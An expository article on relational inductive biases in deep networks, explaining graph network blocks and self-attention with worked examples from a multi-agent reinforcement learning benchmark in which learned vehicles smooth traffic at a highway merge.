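# Relational inductive biases in deep networks and how attention supplies them for multi-agent learning

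## Reinforcement learning with several agents

A relational inductive bias is an assumption, built into a learning system before it receives any data, about which things in its input are separate entities and how those entities may affect one another. Attention, the core layer of the transformer networks behind today's language models, is one way to build such an assumption into a neural network. Both ideas come from deep learning in general, but they matter a good deal in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents (vehicles, robots, players in a game) learn by trial and error to act in a shared world.

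*Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018) turned the merging of two single-lane roads into a standard test for learning algorithms. *From sim-to-real* (Vinitsky, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reprints the benchmark, gives the details. About 2,000 vehicles an hour arrive on the main road and 100 on the ramp. Each vehicle that joins disturbs the ones behind it, and the disturbance travels backwards as a stop-and-go wave. Most of the simulated cars follow a simple model of human driving. A learning system controls the rest, which make up between a tenth and a third of the traffic on the main road, depending on the version of the task. It can smooth out the waves only by making those vehicles speed up or slow down.

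### The basic terms

The *state* $s_t$ is the full condition of the world at time $t$, which on the road means the position and speed of every vehicle. An *action* $a_t$ is what the learner does in that state, here an acceleration within fixed bounds. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

An agent seldom has access to the whole state. Instead, it receives an *observation* $o$ with probability $\Pr(o \mid a, s')$, where $a$ is the action just taken and $s'$ is the state that followed. In the merge task, each controlled vehicle observes five numbers: its own speed, the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, and the gaps to both.

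After every step the environment returns a *reward*, a single number $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ that measures how well things are going. For the merge, Vinitsky and colleagues used

$$r = \frac{\max\left(\lVert v_{des}\mathbf{1}\rVert - \lVert v_{des}\mathbf{1} - v\rVert,\; 0\right)}{\lVert v_{des}\mathbf{1}\rVert} \;-\; c\sum_{i}\max(h_{max} - h_i,\; 0).$$

Here $v$ lists the speeds of all vehicles, including human-driven ones, and $v_{des}$ is a high target speed. The fraction equals 1 when all vehicles drive at the target speed and 0 when they all stand still. The second term, with weight $c$, subtracts a penalty whenever the gap $h_i$ in front of a controlled vehicle falls below $h_{max}$, because dense traffic leads to stop-and-go waves.

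A *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network and $\theta$ stands for its weights. (With partial observation, the policy takes the agent's observation, or its history of observations, in place of $s$.) Training searches for weights that make the expected sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* is that same expected sum, counted from a given state onwards:

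$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \;\Big|\; s_t = s\right].$$

Nobody knows the true value function in a problem of any size, so many methods train a second network to estimate it. That is the *actor-critic* scheme. The actor is the policy; the critic is the estimate $\hat V$. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the simplest version as follows, with $\eta$ for the size of the learning step:

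$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\gamma^{t}\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s).$$

The quantity $\delta$ is positive when a step goes better than the critic predicted, and the update then makes the action more likely. When the step goes worse, $\delta$ is negative and the update makes the action less likely. After training, only the actor is used to drive the car, so information about other vehicles that was given only to the critic can affect driving only through the updates made during training.

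Both networks consist of layers. A fully connected layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ a list of learned offsets, and $\sigma$ a simple non-linear function applied to each entry. A plain stack of such layers is a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP. Every input number has its own column of weights in the first $W$, a detail that causes trouble once the input describes a changing crowd of vehicles.

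### What other agents add

For one agent among several, the others are part of the environment, and they change as they learn. Suppose controlled vehicle $i$ treats everything outside itself as its world. The chance that its action $a_i$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ lists the actions of all the other agents. The physics of the road, $P$, stays the same throughout. The policies $\pi_j$ shift with every training update, and $P_i$ shifts with them. A vehicle may learn to open a gap before the merge at a time when the controlled vehicle behind it hangs back; once the follower learns to close up, the lesson is out of date.

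*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the field's standard textbook, describes this as a moving target that can produce cyclic and unstable learning. The harm depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, provably converges for a single agent in a fully observed world, but Amato notes that it may never converge when several agents each run it separately. Policy-gradient methods, which include actor-critic, still reach a local optimum under mild assumptions if all agents update at the same time and on the same experience.

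A shared reward also makes it difficult to work out which agents earned it. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a foraging game in which robots of different skill levels pick up items. All the robots choose "collect" and the team receives +1. One robot's level was too low for its action to have any effect, but the state, actions and reward don't show this directly. Driving agents also share a single reward. Vinitsky observes that in the larger traffic tasks of the same benchmark suite, an opposite effect elsewhere in the road network can hide the good or bad effect of any one action.

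The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with four actions each have $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, and seventeen such agents have more than 17 billion, so a method that scores every combination soon becomes impractical. If each agent has its own distribution over its own actions, the five agents need only $5 \times 4 = 20$ outputs, but they can no longer coordinate their random choices within a step. If they choose one after another, each taking account of the earlier choices, they still need only 20 outputs, but each agent must know what the earlier ones picked. Albrecht and colleagues reported in 2024 that experiments commonly used between two and ten agents, even with deep learning.

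Finally, the number of agents can vary. Board games and most laboratory tasks fix it in advance, but on a road, vehicles enter and leave all the time. Wright and Horowitz (2019) started from this variability in *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, on the grounds that many real applications share it.

### Who has which information, and when

Researchers sort multi-agent methods by the information available while the agents learn and while they act.

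In *decentralised training and execution*, each agent learns from its own observations and actions plus the reward, and acts on its own observations. Each agent can use any single-agent algorithm, because it learns as though it were alone. Agents that have no simulator and must learn while deployed have to be trained this way.

*Centralised training with decentralised execution* lets the learning algorithm use anything a simulator can provide, including the other agents' observations and the true state, as long as each trained policy needs only the information its own agent will have when it acts. The best-known example is a centralised critic, which takes in the observations or actions of all agents and is discarded after training. Amato calls this the most common arrangement and says that, to Amato's knowledge, nobody has formally defined it.

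Under *centralised training and execution*, one controller receives every observation and issues every action. This amounts to a single agent with a very large action space. Vinitsky and colleagues solved the merge task this way, partly because the software libraries of the time did not support several learners.

The distinction between centralised and decentralised execution is less clear when agents can observe or communicate with one another. Wright and Horowitz call their policy decentralised because each vehicle computes its own action from whatever it knows about the others. Amato classes a transformer-based method as centralised execution because each agent's action depends on all the agents' observations and on the actions chosen by the agents before it. Stating what each policy must receive when it acts is more useful for comparing methods than the label.

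In *parameter sharing*, which can be used across these arrangements, all agents use one set of network weights and each agent's experience helps train it. Seventeen vehicles then yield seventeen training examples per time step, and the network stays the same size however many vehicles there are. The agents can still behave differently because each acts on its own observations, and a designer who wants more specialisation can add the agent's index to the input. The technique suits agents with the same kinds of observation and action, though researchers have also adapted it to mixed groups. Amato points out that it counts as centralised training, because separate agents out in the world could not keep updating one common network. Some well-known results for "independent" learners therefore rely partly on centralised training. For example, the standard implementations of independent PPO, a multi-agent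 version of a popular actor-critic algorithm, share parameters.

### Why an MLP pads and truncates

Parameter sharing determines how many policies there are, but each policy must still handle a varying number of other vehicles. This is a problem for an MLP because its fixed table of weights requires a fixed number of inputs.

The three versions of the merge task allow at most 5, 13 or 17 controlled vehicles. Each vehicle is described by five numbers, so the centralised controller's input has 25, 65 or 85 entries. With 85 entries and a first layer of 64 units, the size Wright and Horowitz used for their comparison network, $W$ has 5,440 weights. That is 320 for each of the 17 vehicle slots, and none for an eighteenth vehicle.

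Vinitsky and colleagues used truncation and padding to fit a varying number of controlled vehicles into a fixed number of input slots. When there are more vehicles than slots, the extra ones are left out of the input and drive like humans (truncation). When there are fewer, zeros fill the empty slots and the simulator ignores the accelerations the network outputs for them (padding).

A network with a separate input slot for each vehicle depends on the order of the vehicles as well as their number. Suppose a unit has weight 0.5 for the speed in the first slot and 0.1 for the speed in the second. For vehicles at 10 and 20 metres per second, the weighted sum is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 20 = 7$. If the same two vehicles are listed in the opposite order, the sum is 11, although the traffic has not changed. What the network learns about a vehicle in the third slot is stored in that slot's weights,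 so it must learn the same thing again for the fourth.

Wright and Horowitz list the drawbacks of truncation and padding. Truncation discards information about real vehicles, probably when it matters most, because the road is then at its fullest. Padding makes credit assignment harder, because the learner has to find out from reward alone that some of its actions had no effect because no vehicle carried them out. The padding zeros are also ambiguous, since an empty slot holds the same numbers as a vehicle standing still, bumper to bumper between two other stationary vehicles. One could train a separate policy for each possible number of vehicles and switch between them, but each policy would need its own experience, which would multiply the amount of training required.

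Despite these handicaps, a padded MLP can learn to improve traffic flow. Vinitsky reports that in the version with up to 17 controlled vehicles, MLPs trained with three different algorithms raised the average speed from 7.4 metres per second, with only human drivers, to between 14.1 and 17.4. Vinitsky nonetheless thought there might be "a more elegant solution" and suggested, among other things, treating the task as a multi-agent problem in which each vehicle uses local information.

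Having local information about its neighbours does not settle how a vehicle should use it. Much of the research keeps the policy network plain and accounts for the neighbours during training, through a centralised critic, an auxiliary loss (an extra training objective, such as predicting where the others will move), or data augmentation (adding copies of the training data with the agents reordered). Wright and Horowitz instead rebuilt the policy network around attention, making relations between vehicles part of its structure, and trained it with an ordinary single-agent algorithm. These approaches raise the question of whether knowledge about the other agents should be placed in the policy network or in the training procedure.

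## What makes an inductive bias relational

Asking whether knowledge about other agents belongs in the policy network assumes that we can recognise such knowledge in a network's structure. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in *The need for biases in learning generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no preference among the hypotheses that fit its data has no grounds for making predictions about unseen cases.

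A network with one weight per vehicle slot is enough to show this. Suppose the training data consist of a single example: two vehicles at 10 and 20 metres per second, listed in that order, with a correct output of 7. The weights from the earlier example, 0.5 and 0.1, fit perfectly, as do 0.7 and 0, or $7/30$ for both slots. If the same vehicles are listed in the opposite order, the three solutions give 11, 14 and 7, and the training data give no reason to prefer any of them.

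The learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose among them independently of the data. A rule that every slot must use the same weight would leave only $7/30$. Imposing that rule also means assuming that the order of the vehicles in the list makes no difference.

### Two definitions

Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, call an inductive bias relational if it imposes "constraints on relationships and interactions among entities in a learning process". They add that this is not a precise, formal definition. It rests on three terms from cognitive science and computer science:

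- An *entity* is an element with attributes, such as a vehicle with a speed and a position.
- A *relation* is a property that holds between entities, such as "is ahead of" or "is 12 metres from". It can depend on context: a stone falls with greater acceleration than a feather in air, but not in a vacuum.
- A *rule* is a function that takes entities and relations and returns something new about them, for example how strongly one vehicle should brake because of another. In a neural network, the rules are what training has to find.

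A formal version came later. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, follow Mitchell in treating prediction as a deduction with missing premises. Let $D$ be the training data, $x$ a new input and $A(x, D)$ the prediction that algorithm $A$ makes after training on $D$. The inductive bias of $A$ is a minimal set of assumptions $B$ such that, for every $x$,

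$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash A(x, D),$$

where $\vdash$ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. In the two-vehicle example, $B$ would contain "the output is a weighted sum" and "both weights are equal". Together with the one training example, these imply an output of 7 for the reversed list.

Mijangos and colleagues define a *relational* inductive bias for an input of entities $x = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$ as an assumed graph $G = (V, E)$. The nodes $V$ are the entities, and the edges $E$ connect those that are related.

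This is more precise than the 2018 wording about who may affect whom, but the graph alone doesn't show whether different pairs share a function. For example, two networks might both let each of 17 vehicles affect every other, one with a separate function for each of the $17 \times 16 = 272$ ordered pairs and the other with a single function for all of them. Their graphs are identical, but only the second network can apply what it learned from one pair to the rest. Mijangos and colleagues add this sharing separately, in their definition of a graph layer, which applies the same functions to all entities. Battaglia and colleagues treat it as part of the bias, which is more useful for comparing networks.

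### Three questions to ask of a layer

Battaglia and colleagues identify a layer's relational bias by asking what inputs its rule takes, where the layer reuses that rule, and which information the layer keeps separate. Their answers for the common types of layer follow.

| Layer | Entities | Arguments of the rule | Where the rule is reused | What is kept apart | Change it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
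| Fully connected | Single numbers | The whole input | Nowhere | Nothing | None |
| Convolutional | Grid elements, such as pixels | A small neighbourhood | At every position | Distant elements | Shifts in space |
| Recurrent | Time steps | The current input and the previous hidden state | At every step | Steps that are not adjacent | Shifts in time |
| Graph | Nodes | Nodes joined by an edge | On every edge and every node | Nodes without an edge between them | Reordering of nodes and edges |

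A fully connected layer has a very weak relational bias. Its entities are individual numbers, and any number can combine with any other. So when the merge controller receives its 85 inputs, nothing in the network marks the first five as belonging to one vehicle.

A convolutional layer slides one small filter across an image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect the same edge anywhere else. This works well because nearby pixels tend to be related and images have much the same statistics everywhere. A recurrent layer applies the same weights at every step of a sequence and passes a summary of the past (the hidden state) from each step to the next. Information from distant steps can reach the current one only through that summary.

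Neither suits a list of vehicles. A convolution along the list would treat the vehicles in slots 3 and 4 as neighbours even if they were far apart on the road. In a graph layer, the designer or the data determines which vehicles are neighbours, and this can change from one moment to the next.

### The solar system as an example

Battaglia and colleagues use the solar system to show that different tasks need different amounts of relational structure. Each of $n$ planets has attributes $x_i$, including its mass $m_i$ and position $p_i$.

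Computing the centre of mass requires no comparison between planets:

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, p_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

With masses of 1 and 3 at positions 0 and 4, the two totals are 12 and 4, and the centre is at 3 whichever planet comes first. A function with this property is *permutation invariant*. In the notation of *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021),

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_M) = f(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(M)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi.$$

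*Deep Sets* (2017) generalised the centre-of-mass calculation into a network, $\rho\left(\sum_i \phi(x_i)\right)$. A small network $\phi$ processes each element separately, and another network $\rho$ maps the sum of the results to an answer.

An MLP's output depends on the order of its inputs, and $n$ entities have $n!$ orderings. Five vehicles can be listed in $5! = 120$ ways and seventeen in $17! \approx 3.6 \times 10^{14}$. According to Battaglia and colleagues, the MLP would in the worst case treat each ordering as a different problem and need training examples for all of them.

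That is a worst case, and the padded MLPs that smoothed the merging traffic were not trained on $10^{14}$ orderings. If a simulator always lists vehicles from front to back, the problem never comes up in training, but the network also gets no examples of any other order to learn from.

Now suppose the task is to predict where each planet will be after a short interval. There is one output per planet, so reordering the planets should reorder the predictions in the same way. This is *permutation equivariance*:

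$$f(Px) = P f(x),$$

where $P$ is the matrix that carries out the reordering. A controller that issues one acceleration per vehicle should usually have this property, whereas an estimate of the average speed should be invariant.

*Deep Sets* shows that, when each entity is a single number, a fully connected layer is equivariant exactly when its weight matrix has one shared value on the diagonal and one shared value everywhere else. For 17 vehicles, this reduces the $17 \times 17 = 289$ weights to two free numbers, one that weights each vehicle's own value and one that weights the total over all vehicles.

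A total over all the planets is not enough to predict their motion, because the pull on a planet depends on its distance from each of the others. Battaglia and colleagues therefore use a function of two arguments:

$$x_i' = f\Big(x_i, \sum_j g(x_i, x_j)\Big).$$

Here $g$ could compute the force that planet $j$ exerts on planet $i$, and $f$ the resulting movement. The same $g$ applies to every pair of planets.

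If the system also contains moons, one might neglect the forces between moons of different planets. The sum for body $i$ then runs only over its neighbourhood $\delta(i)$, and these neighbourhoods define a graph. On a single-lane road with 17 vehicles, linking each vehicle only to those directly ahead and behind cuts the 272 ordered pairs to 32.

Functions can also take three or four entities at a time instead of two. A single function $g(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of all the entities at once is much like a fully connected layer. Relational bias is therefore a matter of degree, and applying one shared function to all pairs is somewhere in the middle.

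### The graph network block

Battaglia and colleagues gathered these cases into one building block, which takes a graph and returns an updated graph. Node $i$ has attributes $v_i$. Edge $k$ runs from a sender $s_k$ to a receiver $r_k$ and can have attributes $e_k$ of its own, such as the gap between two vehicles. The symbol $u$ stands for anything that concerns the whole system, such as a speed limit. The core of the block has three steps:

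$$e'_k = \phi^e(e_k, v_{r_k}, v_{s_k}, u) \qquad \text{(edge update)}$$

$$\bar{e}'_i = \rho^{e \to v}\big(\{e'_k : r_k = i\}\big) \qquad \text{(aggregation)}$$

$$v'_i = \phi^v(\bar{e}'_i, v_i, u) \qquad \text{(node update)}$$

The edge update computes a message for each related pair. Aggregation combines the messages that arrive at a node, and the node update uses the result to revise that node's attributes. A full block then updates $u$ from the combined edges and nodes. The functions $\phi^e$ and $\phi^v$ are usually small neural networks. The aggregation has to ignore the order of the messages and accept any number of them, so designers use a sum, a mean or a maximum.

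Three vehicles A, B and C drive in a row at 10, 20 and 18 metres per second, with edges in both directions between neighbours. Each message is the sender's speed minus the receiver's. Each vehicle aggregates its incoming messages by summing them, then adds a tenth of the sum to its own speed. B receives $-10$ from A and $-2$ from C, a total of $-12$, and slows to 18.8. A receives $+10$ and speeds up to 11. C receives $+2$ and speeds up to 18.2. Listing the vehicles as C, A, B would change none of these speeds, and a fourth vehicle could join without any new weights. In a trained network, a learned function would replace the fixed subtraction.

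Every edge uses the same function, so every edge helps train it. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of four balls connected by springs, which provide $4 \times 3 = 12$ examples of the interaction in a single scene. Seventeen fully linked vehicles would provide 272 at each time step. These carry less information than 272 independent examples because they all come from the same traffic, but an MLP would have to learn separate weights for each slot from the same data. Battaglia and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which networks of this type, trained to predict the motion of physical objects, still worked with half or double the number of objects.

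After $m$ stacked blocks, a node can receive information from at most $m$ edges away, leaving aside the shared information $u$. If vehicles are linked only to their direct neighbours, information about a slowdown five vehicles ahead takes five blocks to reach the vehicle that should respond.

Many architectures are variants of this block. The *Deep Sets* network leaves out the edge update, and self-attention aggregates with a weighted average.

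The designer still has to decide which graph to use. A molecule comes with its bonds, but Battaglia and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the cases where someone has to infer or assume the relations. The simplest assumption is an edge between every pair of entities, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of entities. Identifying the entities can also be difficult when the input is camera pixels rather than a traffic simulator's list of vehicles. In 2018, Battaglia and colleagues knew of no single method that could reliably extract separate objects from raw sensory data.

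### Biases that are not relational

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is an inductive bias with no relational content. In the two-vehicle example, the weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares are 0.14 and 0.28, which give an output of 5.6 for the reversed list. Weight decay picks one of the many solutions without reference to vehicles or how they affect one another. Battaglia and colleagues put several other standard techniques in this class, including dropout (switching off random units during training), normalisation, the choice of optimisation algorithm, and data augmentation.

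Data augmentation may not belong on that list. With reordered copies added, the data in the two-vehicle example contain both $(10, 20) \to 7$ and $(20, 10) \to 7$. The only weights that fit both are $7/30$ and $7/30$, the same as under the equal-weights rule. Both methods make the same assumption about traffic, one through the training data and the other through the network's structure. In a large network the results can differ, because augmentation only pushes the outputs to agree on the training examples, while a structural constraint holds for every possible input.

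### Bias and ability

A network may reason about relations without having a relational inductive bias. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, compared plain MLPs with transformers on tasks that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. In one task, the network received five points on a circle and a query point, and had to pick the point closest to the query. In another, it received six points and had to find the one moved away from the rest. With the same amount of computation, the MLPs reached a lower error than the transformers. They also performed better when the circle was a different size, or the odd point was further out, than in training.

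These networks trained on an endless stream of new examples, where a weak bias does the least harm. Tong and Pehlevan expect that transformers and other networks with stronger biases could perform better when data are limited. That caveat matters a good deal for reinforcement learning, where each example has to come from a simulator or a real road.

Conversely, a network built to compare entities may fail to draw a relational conclusion. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, studied transitive inference, the step from A > B and B > C to A > C. They trained small transformers on a ranking of images, using only pairs that were next to each other in the ranking. These examples do not determine the correct answer for A and C, so the network's answer reveals its bias.

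When the ranking of seven images stayed fixed throughout training, the network could store the ranking in its weights and inferred that A ranks above C. When each input came with a new ranking, the same architecture learned to look up the matching pair and copy the answer. It then did no better than chance on non-adjacent pairs, except those that included the top or bottom image. It learned to make the inference when training also included non-adjacent pairs or began with linear regression problems.

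The architecture determines which entities a network can compare and where it shares what it learns, but the network's outputs still depend on training. An attention-based architecture alone is therefore not evidence that a policy has learned to coordinate.

### Three borderline cases

In the merge task, the observation given to each vehicle's MLP includes the gaps to its neighbours. A gap is a relation, so the designer has already built some relational information into the input. If the input contained only gaps and no absolute positions, the policy could not react differently to the same traffic pattern a kilometre further on, which constrains what it can learn. Inside the MLP, however, each gap is just another input number, and each input slot has its own weights.

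Tong and Pehlevan tested a strong version of this design. Their "relationally bottlenecked" MLP received only hand-made relations between points. In the circle task, these were the five dot products between the query and each point, a measure of similarity. The correct answer is the largest of the five, and this network learned the task with less computation than any other. But after training on points listed clockwise, it failed when the same points came in random order, as did the plain MLP and the transformer.

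The likely reason is Mitchell's problem again. The dot products of five evenly spaced points in clockwise order follow a regular pattern, and many different settings of the final layer pick out the largest one as long as that pattern holds. The relational inputs did not force the network to treat all five slots alike. They are best regarded as giving the whole system a partial relational bias, since the network itself does not share rules across slots.

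Sorting vehicles by distance, nearest first, turns every ordering of the same traffic into the same input, so even an MLP becomes permutation invariant. However, the output can jump when a vehicle moves only slightly. Suppose that, with the same two vehicles and the weights 0.5 and 0.1 again, the slower vehicle is 30.0 metres away and the faster one 30.1. If the faster one comes 0.2 metres closer, the two swap slots and the output jumps from 7 to 11. On a single lane without overtaking, the order along the road never changes, so sorting does no harm. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) points out that in several dimensions, no ordering is stable in general under small movements.

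Qi and colleagues also measured the difference by training networks to recognise 40 types of object from 1,024 points on each object's surface. An MLP given unsorted points classified 24.2 per cent of objects correctly, and sorting the points raised this to 45.0 per cent. A network that applied one shared function to every point, then took the maximum of each resulting feature, reached 87.1 per cent. Sorting makes the input order irrelevant, but the MLP still has to learn separate weights for each position. The gap between 45 and 87 per cent probably reflects both this lack of sharing and the instability of the sorted order, but the experiment does not separate them.

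The *Deep Sets* network processes each entity separately and then sums the results. Battaglia and colleagues still count it as relational because its output cannot depend on the order of the entities.

It can even compute comparisons indirectly. To measure how much speeds differ within a group, one could add up the squared differences over all pairs. But the same quantity follows from three simple totals:

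$$\sum_{i<j} (x_i - x_j)^2 = n \sum_i x_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2.$$

For speeds of 10, 20 and 18, the left side is $100 + 64 + 4 = 168$ and the right side is $3 \times 824 - 48^2 = 168$. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) states a general theorem that a continuous function of a set of up to $p$ numbers is permutation invariant exactly when it can be written in the summing form, with $p$ numbers to describe each element. The summing network can therefore represent any comparison in principle, if it uses enough numbers to describe each element. Its bias makes order irrelevant but doesn't make it easier to learn how one particular vehicle affects another.

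### The cost of a wrong assumption

An inductive bias reduces the data a network needs only if it is true of the task. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases, using the example of a network that must give the same answer when an image of a digit is turned upside down. This symmetry is *correct* for a 0 and *incorrect* for a 6, because an upside-down 6 is a 9. It is *extrinsic* for a 4, because an upside-down 4 does not occur in the data. The constraint then contradicts nothing in the data, but it may still help or harm learning.

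Incorrect symmetry sets a floor under the error. Group together all inputs that the symmetry turns into one another; such a group is an *orbit*. The network has to give every input in an orbit the same label, so the best it can do is choose the most probable one. With $p(z)$ for the probability of input $z$ and $f(z)$ for its true label, a classifier $h$ on a finite set of inputs has

$$\text{err}(h) \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{orbits}} \; \min_{y} \sum_{\substack{z \in \text{orbit} \\ f(z) \neq y}} p(z).$$

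In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, two inputs in the same orbit have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. The constrained network must get one of them wrong, so its error is at least 0.3, and neither more data nor a larger network can lower that minimum. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) notes that an unconstrained network can, in principle, reach any desired accuracy on the same task.

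The same problem can arise when a driving policy receives the speeds of the vehicles ahead and behind as an unordered pair, such as 10 and 20 metres per second. The right response might be an acceleration of $-1$ if the slow vehicle is in front and $+1$ if it is behind, but the policy cannot tell these situations apart. If they are equally common, the output with the smallest squared error is 0, which is wrong in both cases. Adding "ahead" or "behind" to each vehicle's attributes fixes this while keeping the symmetry. Battaglia and colleagues note that designers of graph networks can likewise encode order in the nodes or edges where it matters.

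Choosing the wrong relations can hurt a network as much as choosing the wrong symmetry. Tong and Pehlevan gave their bottlenecked MLP a task in which five points lay along a line and a sixth lay slightly off it. The dot products that had worked well before did not directly show which point was the odd one, and the network failed to learn the task, while a plain MLP learned it. Adding two layers between the relations and the output was enough to fix this, because the dot products contained the necessary information but the original network was not flexible enough to use it.

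## Why attention counts as a relational inductive bias

A graph network block needs a graph as input. Self-attention supplies one by linking every pair of entities and calculating each link's weight from the entities themselves. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer around this calculation for machine translation, where the entities were tokens (words or pieces of words). The same calculation works when the entities are vehicles.

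### One attention layer, step by step

Each entity $i$ enters the layer as a row of numbers $x_i$. The layer multiplies this row by three tables of learned weights:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V.$$

The *query* $q_i$ describes the entity as a receiver of information and the *key* $k_i$ describes it as a possible sender. The *value* $v_i$ is the information it sends, and has nothing to do with the value function of reinforcement learning. Queries and keys have the same length $d_k$, so the layer can compare any receiver $i$ with any sender $j$ by a scaled dot product:

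$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

A *softmax* turns each receiver's scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used $d_k = 64$, which gives a standard deviation of 8. Unscaled scores of 16, 8 and 0 would give the first sender more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Dividing them by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers that share to 67 per cent. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax is almost flat when one weight dominates, which leaves very little gradient for training.

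Suppose three vehicles A, B and C drive at 10, 20 and 30 metres per second, and speed is their only attribute. After training, each vehicle's query is $2 - \text{speed}/10$, its key is $3 - \text{speed}/10$ and its value is its speed. The constants 2 and 3 are learned offsets, which many implementations add to the three tables. Queries and keys are single numbers, so the scaling divides by 1.

| Vehicle | Query | Key | Value | Weights on A, B, C | Output |
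|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 14.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 20.0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 30 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 25.8 |

For A, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weights. The output is $0.665 \times 10 + 0.245 \times 20 + 0.090 \times 30 \approx 14.2$.

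If the simulator lists the vehicles as C, A, B, the outputs are 25.8, 14.2 and 20.0, so each vehicle keeps its own result. If C leaves the road, A's weights become 0.73 and 0.27 and its output falls to 12.7. The network needs no modification and no placeholder for C.

A transformer runs several such calculations in parallel. Each one, called a *head*, has its own three tables, and the layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned table. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads because averaging within a single head loses detail. For example, a head that splits its weight evenly between two vehicles returns 20 whether they travel at 10 and 30 metres per second or both at 20. A second head that gives the slower vehicle more weight would return less than 20 in the first case and 20 in the second.

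The number of learned weights in an attention layer does not depend on the number of entities. Wright and Horowitz used four heads of 16 units in their driving policy. With five numbers per vehicle, the query, key and value matrices hold $3 \times 4 \times 5 \times 16 = 960$ weights for any number of vehicles. The first layer of the padded MLP had 5,440 weights.

### Why the order of the entities cannot matter

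The reordering in the example works for every attention layer, and the proof takes four lines. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the entities, and let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be the matrices of their queries, keys and values. Let $S$ be the matrix of scores, $\alpha$ the matrix of weights, and $P$ the matrix that reorders the rows.

1. Every row meets the same learned tables, so replacing $X$ with $PX$ turns $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$.
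2. The scores become $(PQ)(PK)^\top / \sqrt{d_k} = P S P^\top$, which is the old table with its rows and columns rearranged.
3. The softmax works row by row, and rearranging a row doesn't alter the sum of its exponentials. The weights therefore become $P \alpha P^\top$.
4. The output is $P \alpha P^\top P V = P(\alpha V)$, because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix.

The layer is therefore permutation equivariant. A transformer also processes each entity separately, using a small MLP shared by all entities and a normalisation of each entity's numbers. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) proves the property for each of these components, so a stack of any depth has it too.

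*Graphical einops* (2026) splits the result into two parts. Reordering the queries reorders the outputs, while reordering the keys and values together leaves the outputs unchanged. The second part matters most for decentralised execution, where a vehicle that calculates only its own acceleration needs only its own query. Its action is therefore *invariant* to the order in which the other vehicles are listed.

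### Attention as a graph network block

Battaglia and colleagues fit attention into their graph network block by splitting the message on each edge in two. One part is a single number that depends on both the receiver and the sender, $a_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij})$. The other is a vector that depends on the sender alone, here the value $v_j$. Aggregation combines them:

$$\bar{e}_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ij} v_j}{\sum_j a_{ij}}.$$

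Vehicle A receives the values 10, 20 and 30 with weights 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The weighted total is 158.3, and dividing it by the sum of the weights, 11.11, gives 14.2 again.

Mijangos and colleagues make the same identification, as does Joshi (2025) in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*. Both put the normalized attention weight inside the message. This is slightly imprecise, because normalizing the weight requires a sum over all the senders, so the message is no longer a function of two entities. Battaglia and colleagues avoid the problem by normalizing in the aggregation step.

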